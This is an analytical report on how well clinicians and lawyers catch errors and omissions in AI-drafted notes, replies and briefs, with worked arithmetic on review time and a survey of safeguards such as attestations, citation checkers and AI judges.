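
Omissions are harder to catch than false statements because nothing on the page prompts the reviewer to recall the missing fact. A doctor can check what a note contains by looking for each statement in the transcript, but to find what it lacks, she has to go through the whole transcript and decide whether each remark belonged in the note. For a note of 20 statements drawn from a conversation of 200 sentences, that means up to 200 decisions instead of 20. Checking for omissions therefore takes much more time and effort, and a doctor without a transcript can rely only on memory.

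The structure of a clinical note makes this worse. A doctor who types her own note in a hurry may leave a heading empty, which can remind her to fill it in later. An AI scribe usually writes something under every heading. A tidy paragraph with three symptoms looks complete even if the patient mentioned a fourth.

Standard phrases can even hide missing findings. Fitzgerald gives the example of a patient with severe asthma who is wheezing, breathing 28 times a minute and speaking only a few words at a time. A template inserts the usual normal findings, including clear lungs, and the AI system then assesses the attack as mild and improving. The note omits the real findings, but its section on breathing looks complete and agrees with the assessment below it. Doctors recorded false findings before AI scribes too. Fitzgerald cites a 2020 study in which 13.5% of documented examination findings were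 fabricated.

He also warns of an illusion of authorship, in which a doctor who reads a note in her own style may treat it as her own writing and examine it less. This would be especially harmful when the note omits something, because people assume they included whatever they thought important. This is a physician's opinion based on research in other settings, and Fitzgerald's slides do not report a test of it on AI scribes.

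He also reports that reviewers preferred AI notes to physicians' notes by 47% to 39% although the AI notes had 55% more hallucinations, and he attributes this to fluency. The 55% probably comes from the vendor study by Palm and colleagues, since it matches the rates of 31% and 20% there. Reviewers could have preferred the AI notes for other reasons, such as more detail, and they may have noticed the errors.

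Advice can omit a warning, just as a note can omit a symptom. Okumura gave four AI models statistics that were too weak to show cause and effect. At least 91.7% of their answers included a warning about this weakness when the request was for academic scrutiny, but only one answer in 200 did when it was for concrete recommendations or a rationale for them. A one-sentence request to reconsider the causal relationships restored the warning in 71.4% to 100% of cases, depending on the model.

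The missing warning was therefore easy to get, but only for someone who knew to ask about causation. A manager who didn't know to ask would have seen a recommendation that looked complete and practical. The study covered business decisions, and AI models judged the answers, so the percentages can't be applied to clinical notes or legal advice.

No published experiment appears to have compared how often clinicians miss omissions with how often they miss equally important invented statements in the same note. The argument that omissions are harder to notice is strong, but it is based on reasoning about the task and the opinions of clinicians who use the software. The size of the difference is unknown.

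### Did the professionals read the text at all?

A simpler explanation for approved errors is that nobody read the draft or opened its sources. Fluency cannot hide an error in a passage the reviewer never looked at. The catch rate alone does not distinguish between the two explanations. If reviewers caught a third of the errors, they may have examined only that third and caught them all, or examined every error and missed two thirds.

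In most of the legal cases, lawyers did not read the decisions they cited. Lee never saw the decision she cited, and the firms in *Lacey* filed research that nobody had checked. Feldman, in *Flycatcher*, went through a list of citations without reading the decisions. Good prose may have made checking seem unnecessary, but court orders can't establish that. Trust in a colleague explains the K&L Gates lawyers' failure at least as well, since they did not know that AI had produced the outline.

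Wilner's case is different because he read the brief attentively and believed it for a time. The experiment on replies to patients' messages is also different. Physicians mostly trusted the drafts, and at least a fifth edited each faulty draft without removing its error. No more than 45% sent any given faulty draft unedited, so at least 20 of every 55 physicians who edited a draft, or more than a third, left the error in. Some may have corrected a sentence at the top and skipped the rest, so this is good but not conclusive evidence that they failed to notice the errors.

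In the dermatology study, at least some of the physicians who gave up a correct answer had probably read the cited passage and misjudged it. The software highlighted the relevant sentences and required physicians to rate every cited passage before continuing. Their ratings were related to whether CORA was right, which would not have happened if they had all clicked without reading. Some may still have done so, since the researchers expected the session to take 20 to 30 minutes, which leaves less than two minutes for each question and its sources.

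A direct test would randomly assign professionals a polished or a clumsy version of the same draft, with the same errors in both. Software would record which passages they displayed and which sources they opened. If readers of the polished version opened fewer sources, fluency would be discouraging them from checking. If they opened just as many but still missed more errors, fluency would be affecting what they noticed. No published study appears to have done this with practising lawyers or clinicians.

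## What happens to checking when the volume of drafts grows?

Because an AI system can write a draft in seconds and a reviewer can open only a limited number of sources in a day, a clinic or law firm can easily produce more text than its staff have time to check.

### Three times the drafts, eight times the errors

The formula for approved errors also applies to one reviewer's day. If every faulty draft contains exactly one material error, the number she approves is

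A = N × e × (1 − c),

where N is now her number of drafts per day and e is the share of them with an error. It looks as if three times as many drafts would mean three times as many approved errors. But that is true only if the catch rate stays the same, and a reviewer with three times as many drafts may not have three times as long to check them.

Suppose she has 120 minutes a day for review and divides them equally among her drafts. One draft in ten contains an error, and if she spends t minutes on each draft, her catch rate is

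c = 1 − exp(−t/4).

On this curve, reviewers catch 22% of errors if they spend one minute on each draft, 63% if they spend four and 86% if they spend eight, so each extra minute adds less than the one before. All these numbers are assumptions chosen for illustration.

| Drafts per day | Minutes per draft | Catch rate | Errors in the drafts | Errors caught | Errors approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
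| 20 | 6 | 78% | 2 | 1.55 | 0.45 |
| 40 | 3 | 53% | 4 | 2.11 | 1.89 |
| 60 | 2 | 39% | 6 | 2.36 | 3.64 |

Tripling the drafts multiplies the approved errors by about eight. The reviewer also catches more errors, so she may think her checking has become more productive. But with these numbers she can't catch more than three a day, however many drafts she receives.

The fixed review time matters most. If she spent six minutes on each of the 60 drafts, approved errors would only triple, to 1.34 a day, but the reviews would take her six hours.

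The result also depends on how hard the errors are to find, which the 4 in the exponent represents. If it were 10, for subtle errors, approved errors would rise about 4.5-fold, from 1.1 to 4.9 a day. If it were 1, for obvious errors, they would rise more than a hundredfold, from 0.005 to 0.81 a day, but the total would still be much smaller than for subtle errors.

Changing e scales both totals by the same factor, so it does not affect the multiple. Estimates of e for AI scribes range from about one note in 20 to one in three. In the example, e would have to fall from 10% to about 1.2% for the reviewer to approve no more errors with 60 drafts than with 20.

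*Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) argues that the checking burden on courts is also growing, because they receive more filings and each filing cites more authorities. If the number of filings and the number of citations per filing each grew by a hypothetical 30%, judges and their clerks would have 69% more citations to check.

### When does an AI draft save time?

An AI draft saves time only if prompting the software, checking the draft and correcting it take less time than writing the text unaided. Estimates of how long the checking and correcting take differ enough to affect whether AI drafts appear to save time.

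*Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* estimates that doctors would need 3.1 hours to read all the AI-written text for 248 notes, or 45 seconds per note, compared with about 14 to 17 hours to type the final notes. However, *For the record* cites simulations in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. At that pace, editing 248 drafts would take 18.6 hours, slightly longer than typing the notes.

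This comparison is rough, because the simulations involved different scribes and consultations. Writing a note also takes longer than typing speed alone would imply, because a doctor has to decide what to say. But the scribe saves a great deal of time if 45 seconds is enough to check a note, and may save little or none if a proper check takes 4.5 minutes.

Reviewers can also save time by checking less. A hospital that measures only the minutes its doctors save can't tell whether the drafts are good or the doctors have stopped reading them.

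### Does checking cancel the gain for lawyers?

Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, argues that AI often has negligible net value for lawyers. He expects any gain in efficiency to bring a correspondingly greater need to check the output by hand, because AI models can't distinguish true statements from false ones, their workings are opaque, and lawyers have strict duties of honesty to the court. He calls this a hypothesis in *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025). According to LLRX's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii*, he doesn't think automated checking solves the problem, because the checking software may have the same flaws.

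Higher stakes make checking more important, but they do not determine how long it takes, which depends mostly on how many claims and sources the draft contains. There is no general reason for checking time to grow to match the time saved.

Suppose a lawyer writes a brief that cites ten cases. Without AI, she spends 60 minutes finding the cases, 150 reading them and 120 writing, a total of 330 minutes. With AI, she spends 10 minutes on prompts, the same 150 reading the cases and 60 correcting the draft, so she saves 110 minutes. If she needs 55 minutes to rule out and replace each invented case, two invented cases cancel the saving.

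If she doesn't read the cases at all, she saves 260 minutes, more than half of them from not reading. These numbers are also hypothetical, but they show why a lawyer short of time, as Feldman said he was, might be tempted to skip the reading.

Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) rejects Yuvaraj's argument. It says that lawyers have always had to verify the work of juniors and experts, and that editing a decent draft is faster than starting with a blank page. It objects that Yuvaraj has no data on how long these tasks take, but gives no figures either. A lawyer with over 30 years in practice replied in a comment that checking AI research is obviously slower when a case does not exist, because the lawyer may search for a long time before concluding that there is nothing to find.

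Measured time savings are a better answer to Yuvaraj, but they come from law students. Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz found that GPT-4 made students much faster at realistic legal tasks, but this does not show that the students verified everything they handed in. The default judgment experiment by Worledge and colleagues is better evidence because the task was checking, and the AI assistant still saved time. So AI can save time even after checking, at least when the sources are close at hand and software has already checked the quotations, as in that experiment. Nobody appears to have timed practising lawyers who fully verified an AI-drafted brief.

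Lawyers could also spend less time verifying if they knew where a tool usually fails. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) describes a lawyer who must choose whether to check the quotations, the claims about what each case held or the legal analysis, without knowing how often the tool gets each one wrong. Opinion 512, the American Bar Association's ethics guidance on AI, allows less verification if earlier testing gives a lawyer good reason to rely on the tool. A lawyer who can't run such tests must check everything or accept a significant risk. Even her own experience with the tool may mislead her, because a model's performance can change without its name changing.

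### A draft for every message in New York

Clinicians can also lose time on draft replies they never use. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analyses the system logs of 75 health professionals at a large New York health system from October 2023 to August 2024. The software drafted an answer to every patient message, including the 80% that received no reply. Use of the drafts averaged 19.4% over the whole period, though better prompts raised it from 12% to 20%.

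NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* reports a median response time of 331 seconds with an AI draft and 355 seconds without one. It adds that time spent reviewing, editing or ignoring drafts often offset the time saved.

The saving looks very small when spread over all the messages. If the 19.4% refers to messages that received a reply, then out of 100 incoming messages, staff answered 20 and started about four of those answers from a draft. Saving 24 seconds on each adds up to roughly a minute and a half. Spending one second looking at each of the other 96 drafts would cancel that saving.

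This is only a rough estimate, because medians don't add up like averages and staff may never have looked at some of the drafts. The 24-second saving is uncertain too, because staff chose when to use a draft and may have done so for easier messages, which would exaggerate it. The 355 seconds may also include time they spent reading a draft before rejecting it.

Discarded drafts can't contain approved errors, but dismissing them can leave reviewers less time to check the drafts that are sent. Suppose the reviewer with 20 drafts in the worked example also had to dismiss 40 useless ones at 30 seconds each. She would have five minutes per useful draft instead of six, and her approved errors would rise from 0.45 to 0.57 a day.

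Other studies of draft replies have also found little reliable time saving. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, which covers 122 physicians in San Diego, links the drafts to more time spent reading messages, no change in the time spent replying, and longer replies. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of such drafts and reports low use in practice, inconsistent time savings, and a near-universal need for editing. Many clinicians still felt the drafts reduced their burden.

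### How much of a draft would a clinician change?

*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) estimated the amount of editing at Dartmouth using 146,000 conversations between patients and clinicians, in which the clinicians wrote their own replies. The researchers used about 144,000 conversations to train models and built test sets of 100 to 300 messages from the rest.

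For each test message, the researchers compared an AI draft with a reply a clinician had written. A separate AI model matched the two and counted what the clinician would have to delete from the draft and add to it. They combined both counts into a score for how much editing the draft would save. In their validation, the matching model agreed with human experts 96% of the time.

The best commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Pro with detailed instructions, scored 26%, and the best smaller model trained for the study scored 25%. About a fifth of Gemini's text matched the clinician's reply, and its drafts covered 43% of what the clinician had written. A clinician who wanted the reply she would have written herself would therefore have to delete most of the draft and write more than half of the answer.

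Without special instructions or training, the smaller models also proposed treatment or tests in 82% of their drafts, compared with 19% of clinicians' replies. They asked about symptoms in 2% of drafts, while clinicians did so in 36% of replies. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* gives the example of a 32-year-old woman taking an acid reflux drug who complained of constant nausea. The AI draft suggested that she might need to adjust her diet, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant.

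Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, told Dartmouth that a physician who has to edit 75% of a message may spend longer on it than on writing a new one. He guessed that the edited share would need to fall below 30% before drafts brought a substantial benefit. By that standard, a model that eliminates only a quarter of the edits may save no time. But Burdick said physicians he works with report saving about 25% of their time on shorter messages.

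The score probably overstates how much clinicians would edit in practice. When the researchers used one clinician's reply as a draft for another clinician, it scored only 24%, about the same as the best AI drafts. Clinicians word their answers differently, and a busy one might well send a sound draft even if she would have worded it differently. The study can't confirm this, because nobody edited a draft for a live patient message, and the researchers have not yet measured how long such editing takes.

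### How long do clinicians spend on scribe notes?

Hospital software can record how long clinicians edit a note before they sign it. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* (Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues, 2026) used these records from 14 emergency departments in Virginia where clinicians could choose for each note whether to use an AI scribe. The study compared each clinician's AI-assisted notes with their conventional ones. The median difference in active editing time was 0.17 minutes (about ten seconds), with a 95% confidence interval from one minute less to about a minute and a half more.

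The scribe may still have saved time, because the measure leaves out the first writing or dictation of a conventional note. When clinicians used the scribe, they typed 722 fewer characters and completed their notes hours earlier, though the early adopters had already been faster than their colleagues.

Doctors need to check a draft more closely when they did not write it, so more errors may get through if editing time stays the same. The researchers also timed editing only from the first keystroke or click, so they could not see how long clinicians had read before that.

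Doctors in the Davis pilot signed nearly 15% of the notes unedited and changed a median of 9% of the words in a draft. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* recommends tracking the share of unedited notes to see whether doctors are becoming less vigilant, but that share could also rise because the drafts have improved. Doctors found no fault in 68% of the drafts they rated, so unless those drafts were unusually good, they must have reworded many acceptable notes that a careful reader could have left unchanged. The pilot lasted only two months, too short to show whether doctors edit less once they are used to the software.

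Averages also hide differences between sections of a note. *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* reports the heaviest editing in the assessment and plan, where the doctor records the diagnosis and what to do about it. Some clinicians used AI text only for the sections they considered reliable, so they had less of it to check. But according to *For the record*, notes became longer in several hospitals that adopted scribes, so clinicians there have more text to check even if they see the same number of patients.

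### Long sessions and rare errors

The worked example assumes that a reviewer checks as well in her hundredth minute as in her tenth, but research on attention makes this doubtful. Mackworth (1948), in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*, studied people who watched a pointer move around a blank dial for two hours. The pointer moved one step every second, and the watchers had to report the occasional double step. They missed roughly one in six in the first half hour and about one in four after that.

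Mackworth studied why wartime radar operators missed signals late in a watch. A doctor who checks one note after each appointment has more varied work than the people he tested, and she can stop to look again. A doctor who leaves 20 notes until the evening, or a lawyer who checks 60 citations in one sitting, is closer to their situation.

People also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked participants to find tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. They stopped searching sooner when tools were rare.

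Some of those misses may have been motor errors. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* that the effect largely disappeared when people could correct a hasty response. A clinician can usually correct a note before signing it, so her catch rate might fall less.

But the problem also appears among professionals at work. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six radiologists later read only the same 100 cases, so that half of the patients had cancer, they missed 12%. These six also knew they were in a study, which may have made them more careful.

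These studies tested how people search images. If people search text the same way, experiments with many planted errors will overestimate the catch rate in ordinary work, where faulty drafts are less common.

### Can a more accurate AI system make checking worse?

If rare errors are harder to catch, a better model may lower the catch rate by making fewer mistakes, but reviewers could still approve fewer errors in total. If reviewers of AI drafts missed errors at the same rates as the people in the luggage experiment, they would miss 16 of the 100 errors in 1,000 drafts from a model that is wrong 10% of the time. In 1,000 drafts from a model that is wrong 1% of the time, they would miss 3 of 10. Their catch rate would fall from 84% to 70%, but they would approve 13 fewer errors.

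The number of errors approved rises only if the share that reviewers miss grows by a larger factor than the number of errors in the drafts shrinks. This is most likely where checking was already very good. For example, a reviewer who catches 95% of 100 errors approves 5. If a better model made only 50 errors, but she relaxed and caught 80% of them, she would approve 10.

The physicians in the experiment on draft replies missed about two thirds of the errors, so a decline in their checking would matter much less. If a better model halved the errors in their drafts, fewer would get through than before, even if the physicians stopped checking altogether.

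These comparisons keep the number of drafts constant, but a hospital might use a better model to generate more of them. In the worked example, if a new model halved the error rate and the reviewer's load rose from 20 drafts to 60, she would approve 1.8 errors a day, four times as many as before. Patients would be safer only if the hospital used the better model to reduce errors, not just to process more text.

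### Time pressure in a pathology experiment

The argument so far depends on the assumption that people accept more wrong output when they have less time per case. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested this with 28 pathology experts in *Stuck on Suggestions*. Each expert estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate on the screen. They had a ten-second countdown for half the images in each round.

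The researchers counted an expert's estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum share of tumour cells for a common genetic test. In 38 of the 560 assisted judgments, or about 7%, an expert who had been right without AI switched to the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI estimate. This happened 19 times each in the 280 judgments with the countdown and the 280 without it.

Time pressure therefore did not make these reversals more frequent, although the researchers had expected it to. But when reversals did happen, the experts' estimates were further from the truth under time pressure, off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. The experts also gave the AI system's estimate more weight when they were short of time.

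Each condition had only 19 reversals, so neither comparison is precise. By a rough calculation, the true rate of reversals under time pressure could be about four percentage points higher or lower than the rate without it. The errors varied so much that the difference in average size could also be due to chance. There is stronger evidence that experts relied more on the AI system under time pressure, because that finding comes from nearly all the judgments and was statistically significant.

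The task may also explain why the countdown barely changed the number of reversals. Pathologists normally estimate tumour cells at a glance, so ten seconds may have been nearly enough. Nobody can check a page of clinical notes against a conversation in ten seconds. Rosbach and colleagues also point out that pressure in a real laboratory usually comes from the number of cases, not from a countdown, and their experts assessed only 20 images per round.

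The AI system still reduced the experts' average error, from 15.3 to 12.2 percentage points with the countdown and from 13.6 to 11.7 without it. They were therefore more accurate with AI under the countdown than without AI at their own pace. But for decisions at the 25% threshold, the system led experts to correct a wrong judgment 29 times and to abandon a right one 38 times.

The formula for approved errors counts every material error as one, so it wouldn't show whether time pressure affects the size of errors. Size can matter to a patient. For example, if a pathologist badly overestimates the share of tumour cells, the laboratory may run a genetic test on a sample with too little tumour DNA, and the test may miss a mutation that should have guided treatment.

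## Which safeguards reduce the errors that get approved?

The number of errors approved is N × e × (1 − c), so a safeguard can lower the number of drafts that people approve (N), the number of material errors in each draft (e), or the share of errors that reviewers miss (1 − c). Most proposals focus on reviewers, because hospitals and law firms can give their staff new instructions right away but can't rewrite a vendor's model.

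Hospitals can choose a more accurate scribe. In *One note in three*, the share of notes with verified errors ranged from 21.3% to 42.3% across the three scribes. If that gap is real, a hospital could cut its approved errors by about half by switching from the least accurate scribe to the most accurate, provided its doctors checked as carefully as before. The Auditor General of Ontario recommended that future purchases require a minimum accuracy score and live demonstrations, so that vendors can't prepare the test notes in private. Supply Ontario agreed to set minimum scores but agreed only to consider demonstrations, and it refused to give accuracy more weight.

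Simple rules in the software can also remove errors before anyone reads the draft. In *One note in three*, two of the three scribes wrote up a physical examination after a telephone consultation, where none could have taken place. A scribe could be set to leave that section out for phone appointments. This would take very little work, but such rules prevent only errors that someone has anticipated.

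### Does confirming a review make people review?

Ontario's doctors had guidelines on manually reviewing an AI scribe's notes, but the software did not require them to confirm that they had done so. The Auditor General of Ontario recommended that vendors add this confirmation step, called an attestation. Supply Ontario agreed but promised only to find out whether it is feasible in future purchases.

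The same audit criticised Supply Ontario for trusting vendors' attestations about security and privacy. A doctor's attestation has a similar weakness, because the software records only a click, which the doctor can make without reading the note. If the software also recorded how long each note was open, the hospital could at least find the notes that were open too briefly to have been read.

Lawyers already certify their filings under Rule 11, and LoDuca signed the filing in *Mata* under penalty of perjury. Such cases show that certification can fail, but not how many other lawyers checked their citations because they had to sign.

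The Federal Court of Canada requires lawyers to file a signed declaration when a document prepared for a case contains AI-generated content. Osler, a law firm, cites a Canadian Bar Association report that the court received three or four declarations in almost 28,000 filings in 2024. If only 1% of the filings had contained AI-generated content, the court should have received about 280 declarations.

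Chief Justice Paul Crampton called the low number of declarations "disconcerting" because more than half the lawyers at conferences raise their hands when speakers ask who uses AI, according to Law360 Canada's *CJ Crampton says Federal Court ‘won’t hesitate’ to impose costs on lawyers*. Some of those lawyers may use AI only for work that the rule doesn't cover, but that is unlikely to explain all the missing declarations.

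In *Hussein v. Canada*, a 2025 immigration case that McCarthy Tétrault describes, a lawyer did not comply. He neither declared that he had used an AI research tool nor verified its citations. When the court could not find some of the cases, it ordered him several times to supply a book of authorities, meaning copies of the decisions he cited. He disclosed the tool only after the last order.

Requiring every filing to include copies of the cases it cites would be a stronger check than a declaration, because a lawyer who looks for an invented case will not find it. A dishonest or confused lawyer could still get around this requirement, as Schwartz did when he answered a similar order with text from ChatGPT. Others might attach real cases without reading them.

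Ontario's courts ask parties to certify that every case in their written arguments is authentic. According to an opinion piece in Law360 Canada, neither this rule nor the Federal Court's solves the problem for people without legal training, who have no reason to doubt a confidently presented, well-formatted list of cases. That is a good objection for self-represented litigants, but lawyers know where to look up a case and can do what the certificate requires.

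Florida has moved from rules on disclosing AI use to a rule on the accuracy of citations. In *In re Amendments* (2026), the Supreme Court of Florida decided in May that, from June 15, anyone who signs a court filing, lawyer or not, represents that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". After a hearing, a judge can punish a false representation with anything from a reprimand to dismissal of the case. Several local courts had adopted their own rules on disclosing AI use, and the chief justice barred such rules so that requirements would not vary from court to court.

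The new rule does not depend on anyone admitting to AI use. It is also specific, which would have made it harder for Rajan to argue in Pennsylvania that nobody had clearly told him to verify his citations. It is stricter than Rule 11 about authorities. Signers vouch for the grounds of a filing only to the best of their knowledge, but the new sentence about authorities has no such qualification. A lawyer who checked carefully and still got a citation wrong would violate its literal wording, although judges may not impose a sanction.

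It is less clear whether "accurately cited" covers a real case that does not support the point it is cited for. The rule requires signers to read the filing, but not the decisions it cites. It is too early to measure the rule's effect.

Professional guidance leaves more to judgment. Under the American Bar Association's Opinion 512, lawyers should not rely on AI output without "an appropriate degree of independent verification or review", according to LawSites (2024), and the appropriate degree depends on the tool and the task. This sensibly allows a quick check where little is at stake, but it leaves the decision to lawyers who are short of time.

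Confirmations like these mainly establish who is responsible, which has some value because a judge can then impose a penalty without proving what the lawyer believed. A confirmation is more likely to change what people read if it requires something they can only get by reading, such as the sentence in each decision that supports the brief. Finding that sentence might take several minutes per case, but lawyers should spend most of that time on the case anyway. Some would probably ask an AI system to find it instead.

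### Citation checkers: existence is the easy part

A citation checker is software that extracts each citation from a brief and compares it with a database of real decisions. It confirms that a case exists by looking up the volume and page and checking whether the name matches. It checks a quotation by searching the decision for those words, which would have exposed the six false quotations in *Brooks*. Both checks have a definite answer, but whether the case supports the argument is a matter of interpretation, because a passage can discuss the right doctrine without establishing the point.

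The reliability of a case lookup depends on the database. *Who Checks the Citations?* tested AI agents (models that can run searches and read the results) on excerpts from appellate briefs. The excerpts included 132 genuine citations that the agents could not look up in CourtListener, a free collection of US decisions. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 65.9% of them as false. GPT-5 searched elsewhere more often and wrongly flagged 25%.

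A database search can also make a fake case look real. Judge Castel attached a copy of the fake *Varghese* opinion to his ruling in *Mata*, and UNC Law Library reports that both Westlaw and Lexis at first imported its full text, with links to the other fake cases it cited. The companies removed the text within a few days, but a lawyer who searched for *Varghese* before then might have found it.

Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, tested models on the harder question of whether a cited passage supports the claim. He took real citations from court opinions and briefs and changed the case in some. In others he kept the case but changed the page, usually to one that did not support the claim. Three legal analysts labelled a sample of the citations and agreed with his labels 84% to 88% of the time on average. The models received the text of the cited page, so missing data can't explain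 their errors.

All 14 model configurations caught at least 93% of the wrong cases. They caught between 37% and 61% of the wrong pages in court opinions, and between 52% and 83% in briefs. Results for three of the models on briefs show the trade-off with false alarms:

| Model | Wrong case caught | Wrong page caught | Valid citations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 54.0% | 5.4% |
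| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.6% | 82.7% | 11.9% |
| GPT-4o | 99.4% | 79.6% | 50.8% |

When models missed a wrong page, they tended to accept the citation because the passage was on the right topic. When Verma instructed them to check that the cited page itself supported the claim, they caught more wrong pages, by 7 to 36 percentage points in briefs, but also rejected more valid citations.

Suppose a brief has 40 citations and one of them does not support its point. Gemini 3.1 Pro would have about an 83% chance of flagging that citation and would wrongly flag about five of the others. A lawyer who reads only the flagged cases would read about six instead of 40, and would file the error about one time in six. If she reads all 40, the software adds very little work and may flag something she overlooked. The checker can therefore raise or lower the catch rate, depending on whether she uses it in addition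 to her own reading or in place of it.

The agents in *Who Checks the Citations?* did better at catching misstated holdings, one form of misrepresentation. With GPT-5, the agent caught 83.2% of them, compared with 52.8% of the wrong page numbers. Many of the holdings had been rewritten to mean something else, which is probably easier to notice than an irrelevant passage. The free databases often lack page numbers, so the agent could not always tell which page it was reading.

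GPT-5 took an average of 15.3 steps to check each excerpt thoroughly, although a typical excerpt had only two citations. It reached the 30-step limit in 29.5% of the excerpts. It caught 84.4% of all the errors, but only 40.8% of its flags were correct. That share would be lower for ordinary briefs, because the researchers had put errors into half of the appellate excerpts. Claude Code with Opus 4.8 caught only 62.8% of the errors, but 76.1% of its flags were correct.

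### Comparing a note with the transcript

Software can check each statement in a clinical note against the transcript to find invented or altered content. Models are fairly good at this kind of check. *One note in three* cites a study in which an AI checker with access to the patient's record agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of the statements in AI-written hospital summaries.

Software can find omissions only by checking the note for each fact in the transcript. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), who also wrote *One note in three*, tested whether AI judges can detect omissions. These judges are models that read a transcript and a note and report problems. The researchers made pairs of notes that differed in a single error. In 293 pairs the flawed note lacked a fact, and in 202 it had something added or altered.

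Eight versions of an automated judge scored flawed notes and a correct copy of each. They gave the flawed note the worse score 79% to 94% of the time when content had been added or altered, but only 50% to 63% of the time when content had been omitted. Guessing would achieve 50%. In practice, the judge has no correct copy to compare with, and the results were worse without one. Two versions flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with an omission, but also 32% of the complete notes.

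Several attempts to fix the automated checking failed. An explicit instruction to report omissions raised detection from 13.1% to 25.6%, but 12.1% of complete notes were still falsely flagged. Fox and colleagues also let software rewrite the instructions by trial and error. For one checker, the best rewrite scored 5.2 percentage points higher than the original instructions on the notes used to select it, but 2.3 points lower on new notes.

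Their preferred explanation is that asking "is anything missing?" gives the model nothing specific to check. It helped to have the model first list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. One system that worked this way detected 24.6% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of complete notes. A cheaper one, which did everything in a single request, detected 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%.

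Even the better system misses most omissions. In *One note in three*, 15.4% of notes had at least one verified omission. At that rate, the cheaper system would flag about 109 of every 1,000 notes, and 57 of those would have an omission. A doctor who reread the flagged notes against the transcript would find the flags useful, but the system would miss 97 other notes with omissions. These figures are optimistic for a hospital, because the thresholds that worked on the test notes did not work on notes from commercial scribes, so the researchers had to reset them.

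Neither system worked when a fact missing from one section appeared elsewhere in the note. If a scribe leaves a finding out of the examination section but mentions it in the assessment, the software tends to count it as present. The next doctor may look only under examination and miss it.

Fox and colleagues also have a commercial interest in these results, but the judges they tested included one that their own company uses in production, which did little better than guessing on omissions.

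### What a second reviewer adds

Hospitals and law firms can also have a second person check the draft. If each reviewer catches one third of the errors and the reviewers' misses are independent, 44% of the errors (2/3 × 2/3) get past both. If both reviewers always miss the same errors, 67% get through, the same as with one reviewer.

Keeping reviewers apart is not enough to make their misses independent, because some errors are harder for everyone to catch. Suppose half the errors are easy and each reviewer catches 60% of them, while the other half are hard and each reviewer catches about 7%. Each reviewer then catches a third of all errors. But two reviewers working separately would both miss 16% of the easy errors and 87% of the hard ones, or 52% of the total.

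A second review also needs extra time to catch more errors. In the earlier worked example, the catch rate was 1 − exp(−t/4) for t minutes of review, so one person with six minutes missed 22% of errors. If two independent reviewers split those six minutes equally, each would miss 47%, and together they would still miss 22%.

Each reviewer may also check less carefully because there is another one. If each catches only 18% of the errors instead of a third, together they miss 67%, about as many as one careful reviewer would miss alone. Several partners read the Chicago Housing Authority motion, and each may have assumed that someone else had looked up the cases.

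Reviewers are less likely to miss the same errors if they do different work. A pharmacist could check the medicines in a discharge letter while the doctor checks the history. In a law firm, one person could open every source the brief cites, while another starts from the client's file and looks for what the brief leaves out. The second reviewer should work from the original sources without seeing the first one's verdict. Someone also has to check the final version, since in *Brooks* the new false quotations came in after the law clerk's review.

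An AI system may be a useful second reviewer because its mistakes differ from a person's. Fox and colleagues point out that the physicians who reviewed draft replies caught omissions and factual errors at about the same rate, between a quarter and a third, while the AI judges' rates for the two differed. This is weak evidence because there were only four faulty drafts. But if a doctor caught a third of omissions, and software independently flagged 37% and the doctor corrected everything it flagged, together they would miss 42%, which is about as good as adding a second doctor and costs much less.

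Asking the same model again is much less useful. When Fox and colleagues combined eight answers from an AI judge instead of using one, its score on omissions rose by an average of only 3.6 percentage points. Asking a different model may help more. In the trial of behavioural nudges, ratings from three other AI models formed part of a warning that helped physicians reject bad advice.

In *One note in three*, adding a second AI reviewer barely changed the number of findings. This is weak evidence against a second opinion, because the panel counted a finding only when at least two models accepted it, which keeps false alarms down. A hospital that wanted to miss fewer errors would act on a flag from either model and accept more false alarms.

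### Changing the order of work

Reviewers could form their own view before they see the draft. A doctor might write down the main complaint, the medicines she changed and anything that worried her, then open the AI scribe's note. This should help her catch omissions in particular, because she could check the note against her list. It might take a minute per patient, which would reduce the time the scribe saves.

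Results so far are mixed on whether it helps to have clinicians answer before they see the AI's answer. In the dermatology study, every physician did this, and some still gave up a right answer. The study had no group that saw the AI's answer first, so it can't show whether that order would have been worse. In another trial that Bokov and colleagues describe, AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first opinion or the second, so the order may matter less than expected. Both studies tested diagnosis or medical questions, where the doctor's own answer is a single choice. A clinical note contains dozens of facts, and listing three or four of them beforehand would protect only those.

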